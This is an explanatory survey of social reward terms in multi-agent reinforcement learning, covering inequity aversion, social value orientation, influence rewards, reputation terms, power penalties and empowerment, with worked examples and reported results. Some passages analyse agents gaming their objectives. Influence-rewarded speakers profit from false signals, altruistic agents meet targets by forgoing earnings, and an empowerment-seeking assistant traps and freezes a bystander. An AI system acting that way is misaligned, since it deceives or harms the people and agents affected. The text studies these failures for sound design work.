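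In Cleanup, the problem is often a fixed division of labour. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (*Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, 2026) trained groups of five agents with a bonus for the other agents' average earnings. These groups collected 1,530 apples per episode, compared with 248 for selfish learners, but the poorest agent earned nothing and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. In groups of seven, the total rose to 2,609 and two agents earned nothing. The name "lazy agent" fits this outcome badly, since the poorest agents did most of the work. They had little reason to stop, because the apples others ate counted in their training reward.

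A division of labour can also arise without a shared reward. In a two-agent version of Cleanup studied by Wei and colleagues, one agent cleaned while the other free-rode in all ten runs with selfish reward and all ten with shared reward. Sharing the reward raised the group's total earnings by half but lowered equality from 0.34 to 0.06, on a scale where 0 means that one agent earns everything. The poorer agent's share of the earnings fell from about 17% to about 3%.

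Agents can take turns in a role that loses them reward, but a reward computed within one episode does not encourage this. Mohamed and colleagues also used the game Escape Room, where three of five agents must each lose 1 unit of reward to hold a lever so that the other two can leave with 10 each. In groups that learned to escape, the same three agents held the lever in every episode. When gains counted for less for agents that had been ahead in earlier episodes, all eight groups shared the role. The group's total reward fell from 17 to about 13, because the agents were not told whose turn it was and the wrong number often pulled the lever.

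### Penalising unequal rewards

Inequity aversion comes from a 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who wanted to explain why people in experiments give money away or pay to punish others. With N players, player i's utility is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The sums run over the other players. The number α sets the penalty for earning less than others (disadvantageous inequity), and β sets the penalty for earning more (advantageous inequity). Hughes and colleagues compare the two penalties to envy and guilt. Below, "envious" and "guilty" mean only that an agent's reward contains the corresponding penalty.

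In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, exploiting a cooperator now gives 5 − 5β, while cooperating still gives 3. A β above 0.4 therefore removes greed as a reason to defect. Fear remains, because cooperating with a defector gives −5α, while defecting against one gives 1. The game becomes a Stag Hunt, in which mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Adding the other player's payoff instead removes fear before greed.

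The formula needs a change before it can work in a grid game, because agents eat their apples at different times. Comparing rewards step by step would make an agent look rich whenever it happened to eat while the others were walking. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade:

eⱼ(now) = δ × eⱼ(one step ago) + rⱼ(now)

Here δ is the product of the discount factor γ and a second decay parameter, and is below 1. Each agent receives its own reward minus the two penalties, which are computed from these smoothed rewards. Among the weights tested, α = 5 and β = 0.05 gave the best results.

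Suppose an agent has just eaten an apple, which brings its smoothed reward from 0 to 1, and the other four have 4, 2, 1 and 0. It is behind by 3 and 1, so the envy penalty is 5/4 × 4 = 5. It is ahead of one agent by 1, so the guilt penalty is 0.05/4 × 1 = 0.0125. Its training reward is

1 − 5 − 0.0125 = −4.0125

Although the social term outweighs the apple, the agent was still better off eating it. Without the apple, the gaps would have been 4, 2, 1 and 0, and the training reward would have been −5/4 × 7 = −8.75. Eating raised the training reward by about 4.7, so for an agent that is behind, envy makes an apple worth much more than 1. A designer who looked only at the sign of the training reward would misread this incentive.

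Envy also gives an agent a reason to fine others. Suppose one agent is 10 ahead and the other four, including the envious one, are at 0. If the envious agent does nothing, its total reward is −12.5. If it hits the leader with the fining beam, it loses 1 and falls 1 behind the three others, but the leader drops to −40, and the envious agent's total reward is about −5.2.

The effect of a guilt weight depends on the smoothing, which repeats the penalty over later steps. An apple raises the agent's smoothed reward by 1 now, by δ at the next step, by δ² at the one after, and so on. If the agent stays ahead of everyone, the extra penalties add up, after discounting, to β/(1 − γδ). With γ = 0.99 and a guilt weight of β = 0.05, that is about 0.72 when δ is 0.94 and 1.26 when δ is 0.97. In the second case, the total penalty exceeds the apple's reward of 1, even though the guilt weight is small.

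### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues found that each penalty worked well in one game. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents settled into having two members consistently clean large amounts of waste, and they earned a far higher collective return than selfish learners. An agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its penalty by cleaning, since this makes more apples for others to eat. Envy did not help in Cleanup. Fining a free rider may push it to try something else, but does not make cleaning itself more attractive.

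In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, even when all five agents had it. Whether an agent is ahead depends on where the apples are, so the penalty is only weakly related to whether it is harvesting sustainably. Envy helped much more, and one envious agent among the five was enough. That agent fined others while they were picking too fast, and the apples lasted longer.

The fines used up much of the gain, so the number of apples eaten rose much more than the collective return, which counts the fines. The guilty groups in Cleanup solved their dilemma without such losses, but guilt worked only when a large part of the group had it, because guilty agents are easy to exploit.

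A simple argument in the same paper explains why guilt depends on how many agents cooperate. Suppose a free rider earns d over a short period and a cooperator earns c, with d larger than c. In a large group where a fraction f cooperates, a guilty free rider loses β × f × (d − c), so cooperating is better only if βf is greater than 1. With β = 2, more than half the group must already be cooperating. (This β applies to earnings over a whole period, so it is not comparable with the 0.05 above.) Hughes and colleagues argue that agents in Cleanup learn some cooperation early, which lets guilt take effect, while agents in Harvest first learn to defect. Envy can still lead to cooperation when agents start by defecting, provided the envious agents fine defectors more than cooperators.

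### Faster learning or different preferences

The penalties might have produced these results by helping agents learn the distant consequences of their actions, such as a bare orchard hundreds of steps later, or by changing which outcomes are best for the agents. A designer could later remove the penalties only in the first case.

To test the first explanation, Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties. Guilt then no longer helped in Cleanup, and envy no longer helped in Harvest. A delay of ten steps, for example, would multiply the total penalty by 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.9, so the incentives would stay nearly the same. The delay mainly removes the close link in time between an action and its penalty, so the result is good evidence that much of the benefit comes from easier learning.

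The penalties change preferences as well, as three small games in the same paper demonstrate. Two agents sit in separate rooms with apples, and one of them has a button:

- In the Dictate game, all the apples start in one agent's room, and its button sends the uneaten ones to the other agent.
- In the Give game, the agent with more apples can add apples to the other's room at no cost to itself.
- In the Take game, the agent with fewer apples can destroy whatever the other has not yet eaten.

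Selfish learners did not press the buttons. Guilty agents pressed them in Give and also in Dictate, where this could only reduce their own apples. Envious agents pressed them in Take, which reduced the other agent's apples without benefiting anyone. Pressing the button in Dictate or Take brings an agent no extrinsic reward later, so better learning about distant rewards cannot explain why agents did it. The envious agents' behaviour is more worrying for a designer who cares about the collective return, because the same penalty that led agents to protect apples in Harvest led them to destroy apples here.

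So both explanations hold, but the experiments do not measure how much each contributes in Cleanup or Harvest. Fading out the penalties, as described earlier, would help to separate their effects.

### Judging agents by what they are about to earn

Smoothed rewards reflect only what agents have already earned. An agent that has just spent 50 steps cleaning has a low smoothed reward, even though the apples it made possible are about to grow, while an agent that has just eaten has a high one. Mohamed and colleagues found that this can defeat the purpose of guilt, the penalty for being ahead of others. With a strong penalty, their agents in Cleanup stopped eating altogether, so the best setting they found used a weak one. It produced 964 apples, compared with 248 for selfish learners and 1,530 for agents that added the others' rewards to their own.

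They tried to correct this with a look-ahead. Each agent applied its own critic to the other agents' positions and added the predicted return to their smoothed rewards. In a version where agents also estimated one another's rewards instead of receiving them, the look-ahead doubled the harvest in Cleanup to 1,353 apples. Each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. The poorest agent earned 252, compared with 96 under ordinary inequity aversion.

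The correction worked when agents could see the whole map. But when each saw only a window of 15 by 15 squares, as in the original games, agents without memory earned nothing. The critic was now evaluating each agent from a small part of the map, so the penalty responded to gaps that did not exist. The reward estimates were still accurate and did not cause the failure. Removing the look-ahead restored some of the cooperation.

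Wei and colleagues instead built the comparison from future returns. They posted their paper in July 2026, but its format is that of a 2022 conference, and it compares the method only with selfish learning, shared reward and inequity aversion. It is therefore weak evidence about how the method ranks among current ones. For two agents, the utility is

u = (a × Rₛ^ρ + (1 − a) × Rₒ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Rₛ is the agent's own future return, Rₒ is the other agent's, and a is the share of weight on the agent's own return. When ρ is 1, this is the weighted sum again, and lower values of ρ favour equal returns. With a = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, returns of 9 and 1 give a utility of (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1)² = 4, while returns of 5 and 5 give 5. Unlike inequity aversion, this utility rises whenever either agent earns more, so lowering a richer partner's return never raises it.

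In the harder version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam is unreliable, both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs with the combined utility and in two of ten with inequity aversion. Inequity aversion raised equality from the selfish learners' 0.34 to 0.60, but its agents cleaned no more than the selfish ones and mostly shared out the apples they already had. The combined utility raised equality to 0.77 and cleaning by two thirds. Its advantage was smaller in ordinary Cleanup, where both agents cleaned in six of ten runs, compared with three for inequity aversion.

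### A target split of the rewards

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned Social Value Orientation into a reward. They first express the current split as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

The angle is 0° if only the agent earns, 45° if it earns as much as the others do on average, and 90° if only the others earn. Each agent has a target angle, and its training reward is

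own reward − w × |target angle − θ|

The angle is calculated from smoothed rewards, as in inequity aversion. If an agent's smoothed reward is 3 and the others' average is 1, the angle is 18.4°. With a target of 45° and w = 0.2, the penalty is about 0.09 if the program measures angles in radians but 5.3 if it measures them in degrees, so reusing a published weight requires knowing which unit it was set for.

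The angle depends only on the ratio of the rewards, so rewards of 30 and 10 give the same penalty as 3 and 1. A target of 45° therefore does not favour equally high rewards over equally low ones. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) points out another problem, which arises when rewards can be negative: the same negative angle can mean that the agent gains while others lose or that it loses while others gain. The paper also shows that SVO and inequity aversion work poorly among agents with unequal opportunities.

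McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at random for each episode. The agents played Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches and a patch dies when agents eat all its apples. All 30 agents had the same target in uniform populations, while the targets in mixed populations varied around an average, with standard deviations between 5.6° and 11.3°. The table shows the mean collective return, with equality in brackets.

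| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 587.6 (0.90) | −9.9 (0.16) |
| Uniform, 45° | 665.9 (0.97) | 1.1 (0.54) |
| Uniform, 90° | 1552.7 (0.29) | 563.8 (0.41) |
| Mixed, average 15° | 553.4 (0.90) | −0.1 (0.34) |
| Mixed, average 30° | 658.7 (0.94) | 2.0 (0.40) |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764.1 (0.95) | 6.3 (0.38) |
| Mixed, average 60° | 860.9 (0.91) | 318.5 (0.64) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1167.9 (0.76) | 1938.5 (0.87) |

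Uniform 90° groups earned the most in HarvestPatch and more than the other uniform groups in Cleanup, but a few agents took most of the rewards. McKee and colleagues regard this as a variant of the lazy agent problem. Most agents can meet their target of giving only if others eat the apples, so a few agents specialise in eating despite having the same 90° target. In Cleanup, the mixed 75° groups earned more than three times as much as the uniform 90° groups and divided the rewards far more equally.

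McKee and colleagues attribute this to diversity, but their comparison does not isolate its effect. There was no uniform population at 75°, so the mixed groups' advantage over the 90° groups may come from their lower average target. The only mixed and uniform populations with the same average target were at 45°, where mixing brought modest gains in HarvestPatch and almost none in Cleanup. Within the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets slightly raised the median agent's return in HarvestPatch when the average target was high (p = 0.030), but had no clear effect of this kind in Cleanup (p = 0.30). The weights may also favour some targets, because McKee and colleagues chose them (w = 0.2 for HarvestPatch and 0.1 for Cleanup) by testing uniform 90° groups. Agents with a 45° target might have needed larger weights.

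In one successful mixed population from each game, agents with higher targets behaved more cooperatively. In HarvestPatch, they more often left the last apple in a patch uneaten and stayed farther from other agents, which kept several agents from stripping the same patch together. In Cleanup, they removed more waste and went to the river while apples were still in view instead of waiting until the orchard was bare.

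### Earning less instead of helping more

An agent with a 90° target can reduce its penalty without helping anyone. Suppose its smoothed reward is 4 and the others average 4, so the angle is 45°. The angle rises to 63.4°, with the same penalty, whether the agent helps the others reach an average of 8 or lets its own smoothed reward fall to 2. If it earns nothing while the others earn any reward, it meets its target exactly.

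The agent still gets its own reward for eating, but the penalty can outweigh it. Suppose an agent has earned nothing while the others average 1, with w = 0.2, angles in radians, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.94. Eating one apple moves the angle from 90° to 45°, and the angle moves back toward 90° only as the agent's smoothed reward fades. If the others' average stays at 1, the discounted penalties add up to about 2.6, more than the apple is worth. Under these assumptions, the agent does better to leave the apple even if nobody else will ever eat it.

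The pattern in the table fits this explanation. In HarvestPatch, an agent that refuses apples helps the others because more apples regrow. In Cleanup, refusing apples doesn't help them unless the agent also cleans. Uniform 90° groups did better than every mixed group in HarvestPatch but much worse than the best mixed group in Cleanup. This is not proof, because McKee and colleagues did not test for the shortcut, and some of the uniform altruists in Cleanup must have cleaned for the group to earn 563.8. A designer can check for the shortcut by recording each agent's own earnings and the others' earnings separately while raising the target. If the agent's own earnings fall and the others' do not rise, the agent is meeting its target just by giving up its own earnings.

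A later version removes the shortcut. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, replaced the penalty with

own reward × cos(target angle) + others' average reward × sin(target angle)

At 90°, the agent's own reward disappears from the formula, so earning less brings a benefit only if it helps someone else. The formula is a weighted sum like the one at the start of this section, with a relative weight of tan(angle) on the others' rewards. That weight is 0.27 at 15°, 1 at 45° and 3.7 at 75°. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, the fear of being exploited stops favouring defection at about 14°, and greed stops favouring it at about 34°.

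Madhushani and colleagues trained agents with targets of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° together in grid versions of Stag Hunt, Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. A negative target rewards an agent when others earn less. The agents learned clearly different policies, with more cooperation at higher targets, while four selfish learners behaved much alike. The researchers then trained a new selfish agent against each group and tested it with unfamiliar partners. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent trained with the varied group scored slightly higher than the one trained with selfish partners in Stag Hunt (0.876 against 0.856), but lower in Chicken (0.696 against 0.745) and the prisoner's dilemma (0.738 against 0.777).

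The prisoner's dilemma result shows that rewarding agents for others' earnings can make them generous without teaching them to withhold cooperation from a partner who exploits them. The agents with high targets learned always to cooperate and those with low targets always to defect, whatever their partner did. Defecting is the best reply to both, so the new agent always defected.

### The three designs side by side

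Mohamed and colleagues compared the three designs using the same learning algorithm, with eight training runs each. They used the additive form of SVO. Every agent received the others' true rewards and saw the whole map. The table gives the collective return per episode, with the poorest agent's return in brackets.

| Social term | Cleanup, 5 agents | Harvest, 7 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 248 (5) | 211 (28) |
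| Others' average reward | 1,530 (0) | 657 (1) |
| SVO, additive form | 1,405 (5) | 744 (3) |
| Inequity aversion | 964 (96) | −1,935 (−771) |

Adding others' rewards, in either form, raised the total most but left the poorest agent with almost nothing. In Harvest, when agents were rewarded for the others' average, a single agent took about 560 of the group's 657 points. A designer who wants every agent to earn something would prefer selfish learners in Harvest, even though their total is a third as large.

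The result for inequity aversion in Harvest looks like the opposite of what Hughes and colleagues found in 2018, but the experiment was not a replication, because it used a different learning algorithm and a larger group in which every agent had the same penalties. The average also does not show what happened in most runs. Its 95% interval is ±4,576, which is what one disastrous run of mutual fining would produce alongside seven runs that failed without heavy fining, with almost no earnings.

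Mohamed and colleagues also ran a control that other work on social terms usually lacks. They added a term based only on the agent's own smoothed reward, which in effect makes its reward larger. In Harvest, this raised the total from 211 to 302 and gave the poorest agent 31, more than any of the social terms did. Part of the improvement seen after adding a social term may therefore come from the scale of the reward and be unrelated to the other agents.

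## Social terms based on what other agents do or can do

Inequity aversion, SVO and summing rewards all require knowing the other agents' rewards, but outside a simulator an agent can usually only watch what others do. Some social terms therefore reward an agent for changing what others do or for doing its share of the work. Others depend on what an agent or person is able to bring about. None of these terms measures whether anyone is better off, so the designer has to work out when influence, effort or control leads to the outcome they want.

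### Rewarding influence

Jaques and colleagues give an agent, k, a bonus when its action changes what another agent, j, is about to do. At each time step, the program makes this calculation:

1. It takes the action that k chose and computes the probability of each action that j might take in response.
2. It replaces k's action with counterfactual ones, which k could have taken but didn't, and computes j's probabilities again for each. Everything else in the situation stays the same, including j's memory.
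3. It averages j's probabilities over all of k's possible actions, weighting each by how likely k was to take it. The result is j's marginal policy, which describes how j would act if it ignored k.
4. It measures how far j's actual probabilities are from the marginal policy, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

If p(a | k) is the probability that j takes action a given what k did, and p(a) is its probability under the marginal policy, the influence reward is

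c = Σₐ p(a | k) × ln[p(a | k) / p(a)]

With several other agents, k receives the sum of the divergences.

Suppose j goes left with probability 0.9 after k takes action A and 0.1 after k takes action B, and k is equally likely to take either. Under the marginal policy, j goes left half the time. The reward for A is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

The unit is the nat, which measures information using natural logarithms. The reward is 0.37 whether going left takes j to an apple that it could not see or away from a fining beam that k has just aimed at it.

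The influence reward, averaged over k's actions, equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much knowing one action helps predict the other. B also earns 0.37 here, so the mutual information is 0.37 nats. Its maximum with two equally likely actions is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, which it reaches when k's action completely determines j's.

The reward also depends on how predictable k is. If k takes A 99% of the time, j's marginal probability of going left rises to 0.892. k then earns less than 0.001 for taking A and 1.69 for taking B. An agent that always does the same thing in a given situation earns no influence reward, however much the others rely on it, so the reward gives an agent no reason to clean the river dependably.

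This basic version requires training the agents centrally, because the program needs access to j's policy. The agents that earn the reward must also act first, and they can influence only agents that do not earn it.

Jaques and colleagues removed both restrictions by giving each agent a model of the others. This extra part of the agent's network learns to predict the other agents' next actions from their previous actions and the agent's own view. The agent runs counterfactual actions through the model to estimate its influence. Because the predictions are less accurate for agents out of sight, the agent earns the reward only for influencing agents it can see. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that this may encourage agents to stay close together.

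### Three experiments

As a first check, Jaques and colleagues built a small game in which one agent is locked in a box and the other can either open it or eat apples, which never run out. An agent trained on extrinsic reward alone never opened the box. With the influence reward, the agent opened it in 88% of episodes, usually within the first few steps. Opening the box helps the trapped agent, but the reward comes from the change in that agent's behaviour. The same term could also have rewarded locking another agent in, if the game had allowed it.

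The main experiments used groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest. The table gives the collective return at the end of training. The figures for inequity aversion come from the 2018 paper by Hughes and colleagues.

| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
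| Influence with a model of others | 392 | 588 |

The first experiment compared the basic version with control agents that could see one another's actions but received no reward for influence. Seeing the actions helped, but the influence reward eventually raised the collective return significantly further in both games.

In one high-scoring Cleanup group, a single agent earned the influence reward. It moved only to go after an apple and otherwise stood still, while the others wandered as they waited for apples to grow. When it set off towards an apple that a neighbour could not see, the neighbour could infer from its movement that the apple was there. When it stood still, an agent cleaning the river could infer that no apples had grown yet. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance honeybees use to tell one another where food is.

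This example suggests how influence can become useful, but in the best setting for Cleanup, the influenced agents also received the influence reward. That gave them a reason to respond to the influencer even when responding brought no apples. The best setting for Harvest did not give influenced agents this reward.

In the second experiment, each agent also sent a symbol at every step, which the others received at the next step. One part of its network chose movements and learned from extrinsic reward alone. Another part, the communication head, chose the symbols and learned from a weighted sum of extrinsic and influence reward. In the control groups, the communication head learned only from extrinsic reward. Groups with the influence reward learned faster and had a significantly higher collective return for most of training. In Cleanup, the communication head did best when its extrinsic reward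 had a weight of zero. The extrinsic reward from apples still trained the agents' movements, so this result does not mean that influence could replace extrinsic reward.

The third experiment used the model of other agents. Because learning to predict others might itself improve an agent's play, the control agents learned to make the same predictions but earned no influence reward. They did better than ordinary agents, but not as well as agents with the influence reward.

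Jaques and colleagues present influence as an improvement on inequity aversion that does not need access to others' rewards. But each version of influence beat inequity aversion in one of the two games and did worse in the other.

Jaques and colleagues also excluded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because the collective return rose when fewer agents were depleting the stock. Hughes and colleagues had done the same in 2018. As an alternative check, Jaques and colleagues multiplied the collective return by equality, and the influence agents still scored higher than their controls.

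### Later comparisons and variants

Later tests found smaller benefits. In *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023) compared several methods under the same conditions, tuning each separately. When they tested the influence reward, they gave it to all five agents. In Cleanup, these agents did only marginally better than agents with no social term. They did about as well as agents rewarded for curiosity, which involves no social motive, and much worse than groups with varied SVO targets. In Harvest, most methods performed similarly.

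Xiang and colleagues trained for at most a million steps, so their comparison covered only the early part of learning. According to *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), influence agents took 300 million steps to reach a score of 200 in Cleanup, while inequity-averse agents reached about 250 in 160 million. A master's thesis from Utrecht University, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, also found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic rewards changed the results in either game, but its author did not tune the settings. These tests suggest that the influence reward needs long training and careful tuning, but they do not refute the original results.

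Other researchers have tried to make the reward depend on where the influence leads. In *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025), agents reward their peers for influencing them towards unfamiliar situations. *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (Fayad and Ibrahim, 2021) instead encourages an agent to act so that its teammates' value estimates come closer to their targets. In a game where two agents must push a heavy box together, agents trained this way scored 147, compared with 87 for the influence reward. In another game, where both agents must reach a particular room, they succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 25% for the influence reward.

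The method also includes a bonus for exploring as a team, so the comparison does not isolate the new definition of influence. The definition also has a weakness, since a teammate's value estimate can be close to its target whether the teammate is doing well or doing badly in a predictable way.

### Must influential messages be useful?

Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent may influence others through its actions without cooperating. They argue that messages are safer because a listener can ignore them. The listener's movements are trained only on extrinsic reward, so it should learn to respond only to messages that help it earn more. The speaker must therefore send useful information to gain influence.

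The evidence fits this argument. Influence was above its average in fewer than 10% of time steps, as expected if listeners responded selectively. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were influenced more also earned more extrinsic reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. However, successful training could make agents better at both listening and collecting apples, so the correlations do not establish that the messages caused the higher reward.

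Even a listener that has learned perfectly can gain much less than the speaker receives in influence reward. Suppose the listener is at the river and cannot see the orchard. Going to the orchard is worth 1 if apples have grown and −1 if they haven't, and staying is worth 0. Apples have grown 10% of the time. If the speaker signals exactly when they have, the listener follows the signal and gains 0.1 on average, while the speaker's average influence reward is 0.33.

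If the speaker also sends a false signal on another 9% of occasions, the signal is still right 10 times out of 19, so the listener does best to keep following it. The listener's average gain falls to 0.01, but the speaker's influence reward rises to 0.49. Training a communication head only on influence, as in the best Cleanup setting, would therefore favour the false signals. Jaques and colleagues point out that a speaker who lies repeatedly will lose influence, but in this example that happens only if it lies more often than this.

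The argument fails more completely with other kinds of listener:

- **Listeners that are still learning.** An untrained network may respond to a symbol by accident, and the speaker earns influence from that response before the listener has learned whether it helps. If the listener has two equally good routes, further training may never remove the response, because following the symbol costs it nothing.
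- **Naive listeners.** An agent trained with honest speakers may trust a new speaker that misleads it. Jaques and colleagues note that their result may not hold when agents meet only once.
- **Listeners that earn a reward for influence.** If an agent earns a bonus for being influenced, as in the best setting of the first Cleanup experiment, it may follow useless messages. If its movements earn a bonus for influencing others, it may follow a message because doing so gives it influence over a third agent.

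A message that helps the listener can also harm the group. In Harvest, if one agent tells another where the last apples in a patch are, the message helps the listener eat them, and the patch then stays bare. A designer therefore needs to check both whether listeners gain from the messages and how blocking or scrambling them changes the collective return.

### Rewarding a good reputation

An agent can also compare its own work with that of others. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, use this as a model of the desire for a good reputation. Their social term for Cleanup is

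−α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is the agent's recent cleaning and c̄ is the group's average. The formula resembles inequity aversion, but it compares contributions instead of earnings. α is between 2.4 and 3.0 and β is between 0.16 and 0.20, so an agent is penalized much more for cleaning less than the average than for cleaning more. With α = 2.7 and β = 0.18, the penalty is 8.1 for an agent 3 below the average and 0.54 for one 3 above.

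The term penalizes agents that clean less than the group average, so it does not directly reward a clean river. If nobody cleans, everyone is at the average and nobody is penalized. The term relies on some agents cleaning by chance early in training, which puts the others below average and gives them a strong reason to catch up. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues report that by the end of training, the penalties were small compared with the extrinsic reward. They interpret the term mainly as a nudge that helps the group discover cleaning.

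The study compared the agents with 120 people, who played in groups of five. Each group played seven episodes in which players could recognise one another and seven in which they were anonymous. Half the groups started with each condition. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and on-screen bars showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked the same, and each person saw only their own bar. People earned half a penny for each point.

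For each condition, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues also trained 120 agents with the reputation term. The anonymous agents received very noisy information about contributions. The table gives averages per episode. A turn-taking score of 0 means one player made every trip to the river, and 1 means all five took turns.

| | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | People, identifiable | People, anonymous |
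|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective return | 604 | 339 | 1,227 | 982 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 422 | 299 | 396 | 337 |
| Turn-taking | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Being identifiable raised people's collective return by 25% and agents' by 78%. People's returns can't be compared directly with agents' because the two played with different episode lengths and growth rates. All the differences between conditions were statistically significant, though the difference in people's turn-taking was small. Groups that took turns more tended to earn more. Neither people nor agents solved the problem by dividing the river into territories, and their areas overlapped more when they were identifiable.

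The human experiment is good evidence that people clean more when others can see who is contributing. The agents' results are weaker evidence about the reputation term itself, because both sets of agents had it and the comparison measures the effect of giving the term worse information. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues do not claim that a concern for reputation caused the people's cooperation, and they accept that other models might reproduce the pattern. They argue that inequity aversion, SVO and the influence reward would not reproduce it, because those terms do not depend on agents tracking one another's identities.

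To use a reputation term, the designer must decide in advance which actions count as contributions. This is easy in Cleanup, where the game can record cleaning. In a less familiar task, the designer may not know which behaviour helps the group, and agents could gain a good reputation from work that is visible but no longer needed.

### Reducing the power others have

The influence reward encourages an agent to gain a hold over others. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, penalise an agent for letting others have a hold over it. They define agent j's power over agent i as the return that i would lose if j took the worst possible action for i at one step and then returned to normal. The training reward is

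task reward − λ × power

In a game with more than two agents, they average the power that the others have over i.

A small game illustrates the trade-off. Two players get 3 each if both choose X, but either can attack instead and reduce the other's payoff from X to 0. Choosing Y guarantees a player 2. X is therefore worth 3 − 3λ and Y is worth 2, so a player prefers Y when λ is above 1/3.

Li and Dennis then trained two agents in a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Both could reach a shared pot, and each had a private pot farther away. The pair could make nine soups if one used the shared pot, but the other could then spoil a soup by adding the wrong ingredient. If both used their private pots, they made only eight. In a second version, mixing the wrong ingredients caused an explosion with a penalty of 100,000. The weight λ was 0.25 in the first version and 0.0001 in the second.

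| Kitchen | Training | Task reward | Power over each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Task reward only | 104.9 | 217 and 204 |
| Ordinary | With power penalty | 94.4 | 86 and 77 |
| Explosive | Task reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 and 242,364 |
| Explosive | With power penalty | 94.2 | 138 and 132 |

In both kitchens, the penalty reduced the task reward by about 10%. In the explosive kitchen, it almost eliminated the damage that one wrong action could do.

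Li and Dennis proved that their objective is equivalent to a game in which a saboteur occasionally takes control of a partner for one step. This suggests a simpler method of adding sabotage during training with probability λ. But at λ = 0.0001, sabotage was too rare to learn from reliably, and one agent was still exposed to an average loss of nearly 300,000. The penalty in their objective includes the possible damage at every step, so the agent can learn from it before any sabotage occurs. However, computing the penalty requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state and try a different action.

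The penalty must also apply in situations the agents do not normally reach. Otherwise, once a partner had failed, the others would have no further reason to guard against it and might rely on it more.

All the Overcooked agents shared the same task reward, so these experiments do not show how the penalty would work in a social dilemma. Cooperation often requires agents to depend on one another. An agent cleaning the river relies on others to leave it some apples, and a strong penalty on their power might make it stop cleaning.

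### Helping someone by increasing their options

For a person in state s, empowerment (control over what happens next) is the largest possible mutual information between their next T actions and the state T steps later:

empowerment(s) = max I(actions; later state | s)

The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose their actions. If every sequence of actions leads to one definite state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. Someone who can reach 20 squares has an empowerment of ln 20, or about 3.0, while someone who can reach only 2 has an empowerment of ln 2, or about 0.7.

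An assistant can use a person's empowerment as its reward, and researchers have also begun to apply this method to language models. One advantage is that the assistant doesn't need to know the person's goal. For example, opening a door helps with almost any goal that lies beyond it. An assistant that guessed the person's goal could do harm by efficiently pursuing the wrong one.

In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied what happens when an assistant helps one person while another is present. They built grid worlds with an assistant, the user it was meant to help, and a bystander. The user and bystander were simulated people who each earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. They did not compete, because both could stand on the goal square at once and neither's reward depended on the other's. Yang and colleagues first trained these two while the assistant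 moved at random, then fixed their policies and trained the assistant, which could not see either person's goal.

They tested four rewards for the assistant, all estimated by simulating the user moving at random for T steps:

- **Empowerment** is the mutual information between the user's actions and final state. Using random actions instead of the best distribution makes this a lower bound on the user's true empowerment.
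- **The AvE proxy** is the variance of the user's final states. It is high when the user can end up in very different places.
- **Discrete choice** is the number of different states the user reaches.
- **Entropic choice** is the entropy of the final state, which measures how unpredictable it is.

The entropy and mutual information rewards differ when something other than the user affects the outcome. If a bystander's movements make the user's final position less predictable, the entropy of that position may rise even though the user has no more control. Mutual information subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the user's actions are known.

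Yang and colleagues used four main grids, each with movable boxes. In the first, the assistant could move around and push or pull adjacent boxes. It freed the user by pushing a box into a hallway, which trapped the bystander. Moving out of the way would have helped the user just as much. The assistant could have pulled the box back but left it there.

In the second grid, the assistant could push boxes but not pull them. This limit made it less helpful to the user, but it still harmed the bystander about as much as before.

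In the third grid, the assistant had no body and could move any box, so it could not block anyone itself. The bystander, who was not included in the reward, still lost control. In the fourth, the assistant could also freeze the bystander for four steps, and it learned to do so increasingly often during training. Freezing the bystander probably increased the user's options because the two people could not walk through each other.

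The bystander lost both empowerment and reward in these examples, and the effects were statistically significant for all four assistant rewards. Yang and colleagues then made 110 layouts of the first grid by moving the key and the goal. The empowerment reward raised the user's empowerment and lowered the bystander's in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, which kept the assistant from blocking it with the box.

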